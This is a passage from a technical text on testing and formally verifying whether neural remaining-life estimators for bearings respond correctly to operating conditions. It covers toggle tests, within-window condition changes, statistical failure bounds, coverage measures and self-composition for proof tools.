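|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88 | 78 | −10 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 60 | −10 |
| 0.6 | 64 | 58 | −6 |
| 0.75 | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 46 | 52 | +6 |
| 1 | 40 | 50 | +10 |

With m = 0, every test with v at or below 0.75 passes. Above that, the estimator predicts a longer life under severe conditions, by 10 hours at v = 1. If the recordings contain no vibration above 0.5, the predicted life changes by exactly −10 hours in every test, as it would for an additive estimator. The violations all occur at high vibration, where the bearing is closest to failure and recordings may be scarce, because a careful operator replaces bearings before they vibrate that much.

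Methods that measure slopes near recorded inputs have the same weakness. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that if a model contains a threshold far from the observed data, the slopes at all observed points can be small even though the predictions cover a wide range. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, call a feature globally irrelevant to a model if changing it alone never changes the output anywhere in the input space, and locally irrelevant at a point if this holds in some neighbourhood of that point. A feature can therefore be locally irrelevant at every recorded point without being globally irrelevant.

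Their measure of global relevance is the largest output difference between two inputs that differ only in the chosen feature. If the whole condition column counts as one feature with two values, the invariant form requires this measure to be at most ε. The largest difference found in a toggle test is only a lower bound on the measure, because an untested window may produce a larger difference.

The engineer has to test sensor values beyond the recorded ones to catch this kind of failure. In the example, ten tests at v = 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95 are enough, because the differences at 0.85 and 0.95 are +4 and +8 hours. A full grid is impossible for a window with hundreds of entries, but the engineer can scale one or two sensor columns at a time in recorded windows, up to the limits of the declared domain.

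A falsification search may also find the violation, depending on where it starts. From v = 0.6, the difference rises with v, so the search climbs to v = 1, where the violation is worst. At v = 0.3, the slope of the difference is zero, so a search starting there never moves. The starting points should therefore cover the declared domain instead of coming only from the recordings.

Plotting the difference against each sensor requires no extra runs and may give an early warning. In the example, the reduction shrinks from 10 hours at v = 0.5 to 2 hours at v = 0.7, although all these tests pass. The plot doesn't help if no recorded window has v above 0.5. Random tests are more likely to miss a failure when they rarely sample the region where it occurs, whereas a formal proof has to cover that region.

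### Condition changes inside the window

In service, operating conditions can change partway through a window. For example, Ladner and colleagues list the current flight phase among a life estimator's possible inputs, and an aircraft passes through several phases on each flight.

Suppose one unit of the network computes max(0, c at step t+1 − c at step t). It outputs 1 when conditions go from mild to severe between two neighbouring steps, and 0 otherwise. A convolutional network can implement this unit with a filter that covers two time steps, with a weight of −1 on the first condition entry and +1 on the second. Toggle tests keep the condition column constant, so the two entries cancel and no toggle test can activate the unit.

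For a window of four steps, let the condition column change the prediction by

−10 · mean(c) + 30 · (sum of the three switching units) hours.

| Condition at the four steps | Mean term | Switching term | Total change (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | −5 | +30 | +25 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | −5 | +60 | +55 |

In a toggle test, which compares the two constant patterns, severe conditions shorten the predicted life by 10 hours. But if conditions turn severe halfway through the window, the prediction rises by 25 hours. Of the 16 possible patterns, 11 give a longer prediction than constant mild conditions.

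This estimator satisfies the ordered form because that form compares only S₀x with S₁x, so even a proof of it would not reveal the problem. The engineer needs the broader property that making any step severe, with everything else fixed, never lengthens the prediction. The example violates this property because making only the last step severe adds 27.5 hours.

Constant columns show little about how the network uses individual steps. If a filter has weights w₁ and w₂ on two neighbouring condition entries and both entries equal c, the filter receives (w₁ + w₂)c. Weights of −1 and +1 therefore have the same effect as weights of 0 and 0. If the condition is also constant in every training window, plain gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount in each update, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. Javanmardi and colleagues write that conventional studies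 assume constant conditions in bearing life tests. An estimator trained only on such tests may respond arbitrarily when conditions change.

Training data with changing conditions can also produce a switching unit, because a network may learn to detect a change in load and correct for the jump in the measured signal that Li and colleagues describe. If it corrects too much, the prediction rises whenever conditions turn severe.

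Thirty steps allow 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, patterns of mild and severe, and the toggle test covers two of them. An obvious addition is every pattern with a single change. The change can come after any of the first 29 steps and go in either direction, which makes 58 patterns, or 60 with the two constant ones. At a millisecond per run, testing all 60 on 10,000 windows takes ten minutes. Allowing up to two changes makes 872 patterns, which take almost two and a half hours.

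These tests would catch the switching unit on every window, but could miss a unit that responds only to several changes in quick succession. Engineers can look for such units by copying condition columns from real flights into the test windows. They can also start from one pattern, flip the step that lengthens the prediction most, and repeat until no flip lengthens it further. In the four-step example, this search can go from constant mild conditions to the worst pattern, at +55 hours, in two flips. But if the first flip makes the third step severe, no second flip lengthens the prediction, and the search stops at +27.5 hours.

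For some estimators, constant condition columns are rare in the training data. *Operating Condition-Invariant Neural Network-based Prognostics Methods applied on Turbofan Aircraft Engines* (Pasa, Medeiros and Yoneyama) used C-MAPSS engine data subsets with six operating conditions and windows of 20 to 40 flight cycles. If the condition varies at random from flight to flight, it almost never stays the same throughout a 30-flight window. Both runs of a toggle test then use condition columns unlike any in the training data, so testing with condition patterns from real flights is more important.

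### Intermediate strengths

Many conditions, such as load or fog, vary in strength, and a model may respond worse to moderate strength than to full strength. The most detailed evidence concerns cars that steer from camera images, not life estimation. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) studied small steering networks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on a highway loop and an urban arterial road with tighter corners.

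Each road had two networks, one trained on clear images only and the other on a mixture of clear, fog, night and low-sun images. The four networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units. They controlled only the steering, while the simulator held the car at 20 miles per hour. A centred car had 2.19 feet to spare on each side, and a network failed if the car left its lane.

Ghalan and colleagues drove three laps with each network under each condition. Both mixed-trained networks kept the car in its lane every time. The clear-trained network for the highway also passed in fog, but failed at night and in low sun. The clear-trained network for the arterial road failed in all three of these conditions.

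They then analysed the networks without further driving. At points along each route, 133 of them on the arterial, they took a clear image and a degraded image from the same camera position and blended them:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_degraded − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1.

Here s is the strength of the disturbance. For each s, they measured how far the network's steering moved from its value on the clear image, averaged this over the route, and divided the average by a tolerance. The tolerance was the steering error that would use up the 2.19 feet if it lasted 1.85 seconds, so a result above 1 or below −1 means the average change was too large in one direction or the other. To cover every s between 0 and 1, they used bound propagation, which calculates limits on the output for a whole set of inputs.

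For the clear-trained network on the arterial road, the worst strength in fog and low sun was well below the full one:

| Condition | Steering error at full strength | Worst steering error | Strength s at the worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| Low sun | 0.37 | 1.87 | 0.60 |

Both cases would have passed if this measure had been checked only at full strength. But on the highway, no intermediate strength was worse than full strength in any of the six cases, so testing full strength was enough to find the worst single strength. Whether intermediate strengths matter can therefore depend on the road and the network.

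The study also found that the mixed-trained network on the arterial stayed within the tolerance at every constant strength of fog and night. But when the strength could vary from point to point along the route, much as a condition can change inside a window, the network's average error reached 1.179 in fog and −1.210 at night. Ghalan and colleagues could not have found this by driving in CARLA, because it applies each condition uniformly along the road.

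Nobody drove the car at intermediate strengths, so the evidence that they cause real failures is weaker than it appears from the numbers. The clear-trained network left its lane on every arterial lap in fog and low sun, and Ghalan and colleagues attribute this to the intermediate strengths. But those laps were driven at full strength, where the calculated error was within the tolerance. The failures suggest that the averaged measure misses something at full strength, and they do not confirm the peaks at 0.41 and 0.60.

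The fog result of 1.01 is also very close to the limit of 1. Shortening the assumed time from 1.85 to 1.83 seconds would bring it below the limit. The low-sun result of 1.87 is much less sensitive to this assumption.

A blended image may also differ from a photograph of thin fog. Ghalan and colleagues rejected a mathematical fog model that reproduced the simulator's images fairly well, because the network responded far more strongly to its fog than to the simulator's. They did not compare the blends with fog the simulator rendered at intermediate densities.

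Still, simple arithmetic shows that a life estimator can fail in the same way. In the formula f(v, c) above, let c be the load on a continuous scale from 0 to 1. At v = 0.6, the prediction is 64 hours at the lowest load, 55 hours at c = 0.9 and 58 hours at full load. The estimator passes the toggle test because the prediction is 6 hours shorter at full load than at the lowest load, yet increasing the load from 0.9 to 1 lengthens the predicted life by 3 hours. The invariant form of the test has a similar problem. At v = 0.75, the prediction is 55 hours at both the lowest and full load, so the estimator passes, but the prediction at c = 0.75 is 47.5 hours.

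The remedy is to run each window at several strengths and compare the predictions at neighbouring strengths. Eleven runs, at c = 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1, catch the failure at v = 0.6, but they can miss a failure that spans a narrower range of strengths. At v = 0.52, the prediction falls to 59.0 hours at c = 0.98 and then rises to 59.6 at full load. The runs at c = 0.9 and c = 1 give 59.8 and 59.6 hours, so the prediction appears to decrease steadily.

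Recorded data may contain no intermediate strengths. Pasa and colleagues found that the altitude, speed and throttle settings in C-MAPSS form six well-defined clusters. A real engine also runs at settings between such clusters, so a test limited to the six recorded conditions would leave part of its operating range unchecked. This kind of failure cannot occur with a condition that can take only two values.

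### Features that change with the condition

Severe conditions usually affect other measurements besides the condition column. A higher load may also raise vibration and temperature, so changing only the condition column of a mild window to "severe" may describe a situation that never occurs. Pasa and colleagues found that changes in operating conditions shifted the C-MAPSS sensor readings far more than wear did.

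In an invented example, a temperature reading τ is 0 in every recorded mild window and 1 in every recorded severe one. The table compares four estimators, and its last column gives the result of a toggle test that changes c from 0 to 1 in a mild window but leaves τ at 0.

| Estimator | Recorded mild windows (hours) | Recorded severe windows (hours) | Toggle difference (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 100 − 20c | 100 | 80 | −20 |
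| B: 100 − 20τ | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| C: 100 + 20c − 40τ | 100 | 80 | +20 |
| D: 100 − 20c + 40τ | 100 | 120 | −20 |

Estimators A, B and C make identical predictions on every recorded window, so no accuracy test on those windows can distinguish them. Estimator C fails the toggle test even though its prediction falls by 20 hours whenever the condition and the temperature change together. If the two always change together, the failure is a false alarm. Estimator D passes the toggle test, but its prediction rises by 20 hours when conditions actually become severe, so the test misses a real fault.

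Raskutti and colleagues describe a similar case in which a model averages two features that are always equal in the data. Neither feature adds any information to the other, but changing either one alone changes the output.

#### False alarms

Like a toggle test, permutation importance changes one feature and leaves the rest alone. It shuffles that feature among the rows of a dataset and measures how much the model's accuracy drops. This measurement can easily mislead when the shuffled inputs are unrealistic. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, warn that shuffling can create impossible data, such as children who are retired.

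Hooker and Mentch measured the effect in a simulation with ten features and a known formula. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance ranked them above three others with the same true effect, and often above a feature whose effect was 20% larger. This happened with random forests, which average many decision trees, and with neural networks. With linear models the ranking stayed correct, so the error required both correlated features and a flexible model.

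They attribute this to extrapolation, since shuffling moves inputs into regions with little or no training data, where flexible models are unreliable. They trained 100 small neural networks on simulated data with two linked features and found that the networks' predictions varied much more in regions far from the data than in regions near it. A toggle test on an unrealistic window may therefore fail because of chance in training, even if the estimator behaves well on every window that occurs in service.

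Even a perfect estimator can fail the toggle test because of the physics. In the earlier vibration-index example, a reading of 6 means a wear of 5 under mild load but only 3 under severe load. Wear grows by 0.05 an hour under mild load and 0.06 under severe load. If the test switches the load from mild to severe but leaves the index at 6, the correct prediction rises from 100 to 117 hours, and a perfect estimator fails. If the test instead kept wear at 5 and raised the index to 8, the correct prediction would fall to 83 hours, and the estimator would pass.

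#### False passes

Fairness researchers have studied false passes in more depth, because a model can discriminate through features linked to a protected attribute. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) gives the example of a hiring model that uses hair length and work experience but not gender. Switching the gender in an application cannot change the output, so the model passes any test that switches only gender, but its decisions may still differ greatly between men and women.

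Black and colleagues instead match each woman in the data with a similar man and compare the model's decisions for the two. They choose the matching that minimizes the total distance between partners and train a neural network to approximate that matching. All inputs then resemble real data. But partners can differ in more than gender, so they treat a difference in outcome as a reason to investigate, not as proof that gender caused it.

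An engineer could match mild and severe windows in the same way, but would need to choose the distance measure carefully. If the measure includes the raw vibration index from the example above, it may match a mild window with an index of 6 to a severe window with the same index, even though the bearing's wear is 5 in the mild window and 3 in the severe one. The comparison would then repeat the toggle test's error. A good match needs a separate measure of wear, such as an inspection result.

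#### Tests that change the linked features too

Another option is to convert the sensor readings when switching the condition. Pasa and colleagues standardise each reading using the mean and standard deviation of readings recorded under the same condition. These statistics can also make the toggled window more realistic. Suppose the temperature has a mean of 60 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C under mild conditions, and a mean of 80 °C and a standard deviation of 8 °C under severe ones. A mild reading of 65 °C is one standard deviation above the mild mean, so it converts to 88 °C, which is one standard deviation above the severe mean.

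This test would catch estimator D because the temperature would now change with the condition. It would pass estimator C, whose prediction falls when both change. The test assumes that the recordings for the two conditions contain similar wear. If most of the severe recordings come from badly worn bearings, the conversion adds wear as well as load, which shortens the prediction and can hide a violation.

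The engineer could also keep the plain toggle test but discard windows whose toggled version is far from every recorded window. This avoids extrapolation but can remove the cases that matter most. In the temperature example, it would discard every window, because no toggled window resembles a recorded one. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) describes a related trade-off in which shuffling a feature only among similar rows keeps inputs realistic but can substantially understate the importance of a feature that is strongly correlated with others.

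#### The case for changing one input alone

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend changing one input alone. They distinguish an object's true features from the numbers an algorithm receives. The true features may be linked in many ways, but the input numbers cause the algorithm's output, and a tester can change one of them without changing the rest.

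Letting other features vary with the one being tested, as they do in the data, can also give the wrong answer about a model. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability and always match in the data. The average output is ½ overall but 1 among the cases with x₂ = 1, which makes x₂ seem important although the model ignores it. Changing x₂ alone correctly shows no effect.

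*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite position for risk management, because isolated changes evaluate the model at points that never occur in real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They compared importance scores based on isolated changes with scores that follow correlations in the data. For a model that predicts loan defaults, the scores based on isolated changes were much better at identifying changes that would lower an applicant's predicted risk. In a simulated study of drug response, where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the outcome, the scores that follow correlations found more of those genes.

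An operating-condition property is a claim about the model with all else fixed, so the toggle test makes the right comparison. Estimator C does violate the ordered form, though it is still open whether the declared domain should include severe conditions with a low temperature. Estimator D satisfies the ordered form, and its fault appears only in a test of a different requirement, where temperature changes along with the condition. An engineer who cares about both requirements has to run both tests.

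Excluding windows because they are absent from the recordings can also be a mistake. If the condition comes from a flight plan or a maintenance record, a wrong entry produces the same kind of mismatch as a toggle test. The mismatch can also occur when the entries are correct, because a bearing needs time to warm up after the load increases. Until it does, the condition is severe but the temperature is still low, and estimator C predicts 120 hours, 20 more than before the load increased.

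## How much a passed test campaign proves

Suppose all 10,000 windows in a test campaign pass the toggle test. Untested windows may still violate the property, unless the tested windows make up the whole declared domain or the estimator's structure implies that the result holds for the others too. Statistics can give an upper bound on how often violations will occur in service, but the bound depends on how the engineer chose the windows.

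### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that a random window from service violates the property. A single test then passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The zero-failure bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true p were above the bound, the chance of n passes in a row would be below 5%, so engineers quote the bound with 95% confidence. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

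After 10,000 passes, the bound is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. A bound of one in a billion requires about 3 billion passes.

Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that the confidence level describes the test procedure. At 95% confidence, software worse than the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing every test. The probability that a particular estimator is better than the bound also depends on what the engineer knew about it beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

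The risk can be above zero even when a test campaign finds no violations, a point that *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). If the probability p of a violation is 3 in 10,000 for each prediction, the next 10,000 predictions in service will include at least one violation with probability 95%.

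The same arithmetic gives the chance of missing a fault. The one-ReLU estimator in the previous section violates the ordered form whenever vibration exceeds 0.75. If 0.1% of windows reach that level, the probability that 1,000 independent tests all miss the fault is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Running 3,000 tests lowers it to about 5%.

The number of tests needed also depends on the formula. Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose alternative, would require about 17 million error-free tests for the bound of 3 in 10,000. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, give an example with a stricter confidence level and an error limit of 10%, where the exact formula requires 73 error-free cases and Hoeffding's requires 380.

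### Many windows from few bearings

The bound multiplies n probabilities together, which is valid only if the tests are independent, and tests on windows from one bearing are not independent. If each window covers 20 time steps and the next starts a step later, the two share 19 steps. Even windows that don't overlap are related, because they come from the same bearing, sensors and machine.

Suppose the 10,000 windows come from 20 bearings, with 500 windows each. In the extreme case, all the windows from a bearing pass or fail together, so the campaign amounts to 20 tests. The bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%, more than 450 times the original figure.

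The engineer can defend the 14% without knowing how closely the windows are related, because each bearing counts as one test, which it passes only if all its windows pass. The 14% is an upper bound on the probability that a new bearing will produce any violation in a similar series of windows, and it requires only that the bearings are independent. For an experiment with 17 bearings, like the one at Paderborn, the lowest possible bound is 16%.

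A model by the statistician Klotz, which Salako and Zhao use, covers cases between these extremes. It adds a second number, λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The probability of n passes in a row becomes

(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹.

If λ = p, this is the original (1 − p)ⁿ. If λ = 1, it is 1 − p for every n, so 10,000 passes are no more informative than one.

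| How failures cluster | 95% bound after 10,000 passes |
|---|---|
| Independent windows | 0.03% |
| Runs of failures that last 100 windows on average (λ = 0.99) | 2.9% |
| Each of 20 bearings passes or fails as a whole | 14% |
| All windows pass or fail together (λ = 1) | 95% |

More windows from the same 20 bearings may therefore add very little evidence. The engineer would need about 3,000 bearings to lower the per-bearing bound to 0.1%.

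Salako and Zhao also show that doubt about whether tests are independent can eventually make further passes reduce confidence in a system. Their example is a nuclear protection system with a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands. An assessor who is sure that the tests are independent becomes almost certain that the system meets the target as passes accumulate. A second assessor gives a 5% probability to positive correlation between tests. The worst-case confidence, meaning the lowest consistent with this assessor's beliefs, rises at first and then falls towards zero, because a very long run of passes may also mean that the tests were all easy or that the pass/fail check was broken. Preliminary results suggested that the two assessors agree much more closely if they have some prior reason to think the software contains no faults.

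### Windows from a different fleet

Even with independent tests, the bound holds only for the distribution the windows came from. Zhou and Wang measured what can go wrong, using detectors of abnormal machine sounds that decline to answer when unsure. They used calibration recordings to choose when each detector should answer, aiming for 90% confidence that its error rate on answered cases would stay within a set limit.

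When calibration and test recordings came from the same seven machine types, including bearings, the exact method exceeded the error limit in 0–2% of trials. When the test machines were of types absent from calibration, it exceeded the limit in 18–26% of trials for three of the four scoring methods. Almost all these failures involved valves, the type on which detection was weakest. The detectors were poor and the error limit was high, at 40%, so the percentages may not carry over to better systems. But both experiments used the same mathematical bound and differed only in the choice of machines.

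An engineer who knows how service conditions differ from the test set can correct for the difference. Wiesbrock proposes sorting existing tests into classes and weighting each class by its probability in service, and warns that this also changes the statistical significance of the results. Suppose 9,900 of the 10,000 tested windows have low vibration and only 100 have high vibration, while 20% of windows in service have high vibration. Even if all 100 high-vibration tests pass, the failure rate for such windows could still be 3%. That would make the overall failure rate 0.6%, which is 20 times the unweighted bound.

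### Failure rates too low to test

Some safety-critical functions have targets near one failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to demonstrate such rates by testing. A failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour flight corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies of the system running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

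Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If each test takes 0.1 seconds, the expected test time is 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs a second, 1.32 years for one input a day and 16 days for one a month. They thought this exception was of little use for real-time systems such as flight controls, which receive inputs frequently. They added that checking whether each answer is correct often takes longer than computing it.

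A life estimator used on the ground may fit the exception, because it might make one prediction a day and the toggle test checks the property without knowing the correct answer. At a millisecond per run, 3 billion toggle tests would take about 70 days on one computer. Finding 3 billion independent windows is difficult, because each bearing may count as little more than one. A simulator could generate them, but the bound would then apply only to simulated bearings. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe the same shift for software in general, where cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubts now concern the test equipment and the pass/fail check.

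*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses past failure-free operation to predict future reliability. For an observer with no prior knowledge, software that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. The software therefore has a 50% chance of surviving another period as long as the test, so a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion hours of failure-free testing first.

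Littlewood and Strigini note that fixing a fault can introduce a new one, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the fix is another long run without failures. Retraining a network can change all its weights at once, so an engineer who retrains after a violation should start counting passes from zero, on new windows.

### What prior evidence adds

Assessors rarely base their confidence in a system on tests alone. Bayesian methods start with a prior, a probability distribution representing an assessor's beliefs about the failure rate before testing, and update it with the test results.

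Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical that this could close the gap. To conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the median time to failure is a million hours, the assessor essentially has to believe it from the start. A good record with earlier products is not enough either. If a development method has succeeded in all n previous uses, and the assessor had no prior opinion of it, the expected probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is about 92% after ten successes.

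Later researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can justify and calculate the worst result consistent with them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for the probability that software will handle its next m demands after k successes.

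Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that an estimator never violates the property and has no view on the failure rate if it does. Before testing, the worst-case probability that 10,000 predictions contain no violation is 90%. After 10,000 independent predictions without a violation, the worst-case probability that the next 10,000 also contain none is 97%. In this worst case, the estimator, if faulty, has a failure rate of about 7 in 100,000. That is low enough to pass the campaign almost half the time, but high enough to make a violation in the next 10,000 predictions more likely than not. If the assessor is only 50% sure at the start, the worst-case probability after testing is 83%.

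Most of the gain therefore depends on the 90%, which needs its own justification. Building an estimator to be monotone provides one, because the property could then fail only through a programming error or a mistake in the argument for monotonicity. For an ordinary network, good training results are no reason to believe that there are no violations at all.

Research on self-driving cars shows that prior evidence can greatly reduce the testing needed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) calculates that, with prior evidence, 69 million miles without a fatal accident can support a claim that would otherwise take 275 million. The larger figure comes from applying the rule of three to a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. But if 43 deaths occur, the paper's conservative method needs 10 to 20 times more miles than the other methods. A later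 study, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), concludes that prior knowledge helps substantially if the design gives strong reasons to expect safety before road testing begins.

### Coverage measures

Coverage measures describe how much of a network or of its ODD the tests have exercised. Engineers often measure the share of program lines that the tests run in ordinary software, but this measure is little use for a neural network because almost any input runs the whole program.

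#### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test activates. *TensorFuzz* (2018) explains that for ReLU units, 100% coverage means every hidden unit has a positive value for at least one test input.

Tests can reach 100% neuron coverage without finding a network's faults. In the estimator that fails above a vibration of 0.75, one toggle test at v = 0.6 passes and activates the only ReLU unit. This completes neuron coverage with a single window, but the fault remains. In larger networks, neuron coverage also ignores which units are active together. Ten units can be on or off in up to 1,024 patterns, but a single test may activate all ten and complete the coverage. Cofer concludes that structural measures are too easy to bring to 100% and cannot detect unintended behavior or missing requirements.

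Low coverage can still be informative. For example, the previous section described a unit that responds when conditions turn severe partway through a window. That unit stays at zero in every toggle test, so a coverage report would list it as never activated, and the engineer could then look for inputs that activate it.

Experiments disagree about whether higher coverage goes with finding more faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage scores for subsets of test inputs with the faults each subset revealed, and found that coverage was not a good indicator of fault detection. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated an earlier study and confirmed that searches guided by coverage uncover fewer defects than searches guided by the network's gradients.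 However, retraining with the gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that the coverage-guided searches had found, so coverage-guided searches may still reveal different defects.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) proposed a measure based on the distribution of outputs in each layer and reported that it correlates strongly with a test set's ability to reveal faults. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviewed that measure and added its own experiments. These studies concern wrong answers on single inputs, so they provide no direct evidence about two-run properties.

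#### Combinatorial coverage

Combinatorial coverage is the share of combinations of condition values that occur in the tests. The most common form is pairwise coverage, which reaches 100% when every pair of values of any two conditions occurs in at least one test. Five load levels, four flight phases, three missions and two environments give 120 full combinations, but 20 well-chosen tests contain every pair.

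Pairwise coverage can also be applied to the time steps in a window. If each of 20 steps can be mild or severe, eight of the roughly one million possible patterns are enough to give every two steps all four combinations of values. The two constant patterns of the toggle test reach only 50% pairwise coverage, because no two steps ever differ. Full coverage would include, for every two neighbouring steps, a pattern that changes from mild to severe between them, and would therefore activate the unit that responds to such changes.

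Pairwise coverage can miss a fault that appears only with a particular combination of three values, such as mild, severe and mild at successive steps. Passing the tests also doesn't show how the estimator behaves between the chosen levels or at other sensor readings.

Wiesbrock objects that combinatorial selection ignores how often each combination occurs, so the share of passed tests does not estimate the failure rate in service. The objection matters less when the aim is to find a violation, because testing rare combinations more often than they occur then helps.

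#### ODD coverage weighted by probability

Wiesbrock instead divides the ODD into classes, assigns each class its probability of occurring in service and draws tests in those proportions. He demonstrates the approach on driverless trains, where the classes combine features such as weather, track curvature and signals. The modeller specifies how common each feature value is and how the features depend on one another, and an algorithm calculates the probability of each combination.

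With this kind of weighting, 100% coverage means the tests include every class that can occur. If the tested classes account for 99% of expected operation, the estimator could violate the property on every window in the remaining 1%, even if all tests passed. Random tests can easily miss rare classes. A class with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 10,000 random tests.

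Even when tests cover every class, the failure rate may vary within a class. Wiesbrock's rule is to divide classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one, though he admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically. An average can also hide a high failure rate in one class. In his example, a system may miss at most one in 100 million people on the tracks. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and two in 100 million with dark skin, so it meets the requirement on average but fails it for half the population.

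The method also gives a rule for when to stop testing. Suppose the allowed failure rate is one in 1,000 and an estimator's true rate is half that. If the engineer accepts a 5% risk of either wrong decision, Wiesbrock's formula gives about 31,500 tests. A campaign that allows no failures needs only 3,000 tests, but this estimator would pass it only 22% of the time, even though it meets the requirement.

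### A probability or a statement about every input

A successful test campaign and a formal proof support different claims. For testing, the claim is

Pr(x violates the property) ≤ ε, with confidence 1 − δ,

where x comes from a stated distribution. For a proof, the claim is that the ordered form holds for every x in D, with no distribution and no confidence level. If the mix of windows changes but stays inside D, the proof still applies, whereas the statistical bound may not. But a proof can be impossible because of violations so rare that they would never matter in practice.

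Testing scales better than formal proof because the number of tests needed for a given ε and δ does not depend on the size of the window or the network. A campaign of 10,000 independent tests gives the same bound for 600 free inputs as for two, whereas a grid of tests over 600 inputs would be impossibly large. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, describes probabilistic guarantees as more feasible for complex systems, but warns that they can miss rare events and depend on assumptions about the inputs.

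In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) trained a neural controller for a simulated quadrotor drone and tested it on random starting states and disturbances. The region in which they verified it statistically was 224 times as large as one certified mathematically for a different controller. They drew the starting states uniformly from the region, so their probability of failure applies to starting states drawn this way and not necessarily to real flights.

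Suppose that, for the estimator that fails above a vibration of 0.75, only one window in 100,000 exceeds that level. A campaign of 10,000 independent tests then has a 90% chance of missing the fault, and the resulting bound of 0.03% on the failure rate is correct. If the operator later keeps bearings in service longer, so that 5% of windows exceed 0.75, one prediction in 20 will violate the property. A sound proof tool could not have proved the property for vibration from 0 to 1, and a complete one would eventually have found a counterexample, however rare such windows were.

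## How formal verification proves the property for every input

A proof tool works on the formula that the network computes. Given the network's weights, the declared domain and a description of a violation, it either finds an input in the domain that violates the property or proves that none exists. If none exists, the property holds for every input in the domain, including windows that nobody recorded.

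### One query for two runs

Most proof tools check properties of a single run of a network, such as whether the output can exceed 50 hours when the inputs lie in certain ranges. The ordered form compares two runs, so these tools cannot check it directly.

The usual solution is self-composition, which places two copies of the network side by side and treats them as one larger network. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, use it to turn a two-run property into an ordinary one that existing tools can check. For the toggle comparison, the copies share every input except the condition. If r stands for the other 380 entries of a window with 20 steps and 20 features, the combined network computes

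g(r) = f(r, severe) − f(r, mild) + m.

The solver searches the declared domain for an r with g(r) > 0. If no such r exists, the ordered form is true. If the solver finds one, the engineer can confirm it with an ordinary toggle test.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calls a similar arrangement a "siamese encoding". The encoding stacks a model and a simplified copy of it on a shared input layer, so that a standard tool can bound how far their outputs differ.

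*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) gives a more general method. It adds a small network in front of the copies to generate their inputs, and another behind them to compute a number that is zero or more exactly when the property holds. The engineer sets the weights of both extra networks by hand instead of training them. One of the paper's examples, a fairness property, closely resembles a toggle test. The front network sets a sensitive attribute such as gender to each possible value in turn and leaves all other entries unchanged. For a life estimator, the front network would replace the 20 condition entries with 0s for one copy and 1s for the other. The back network would compute f(r, mild) − f(r, severe) − m.

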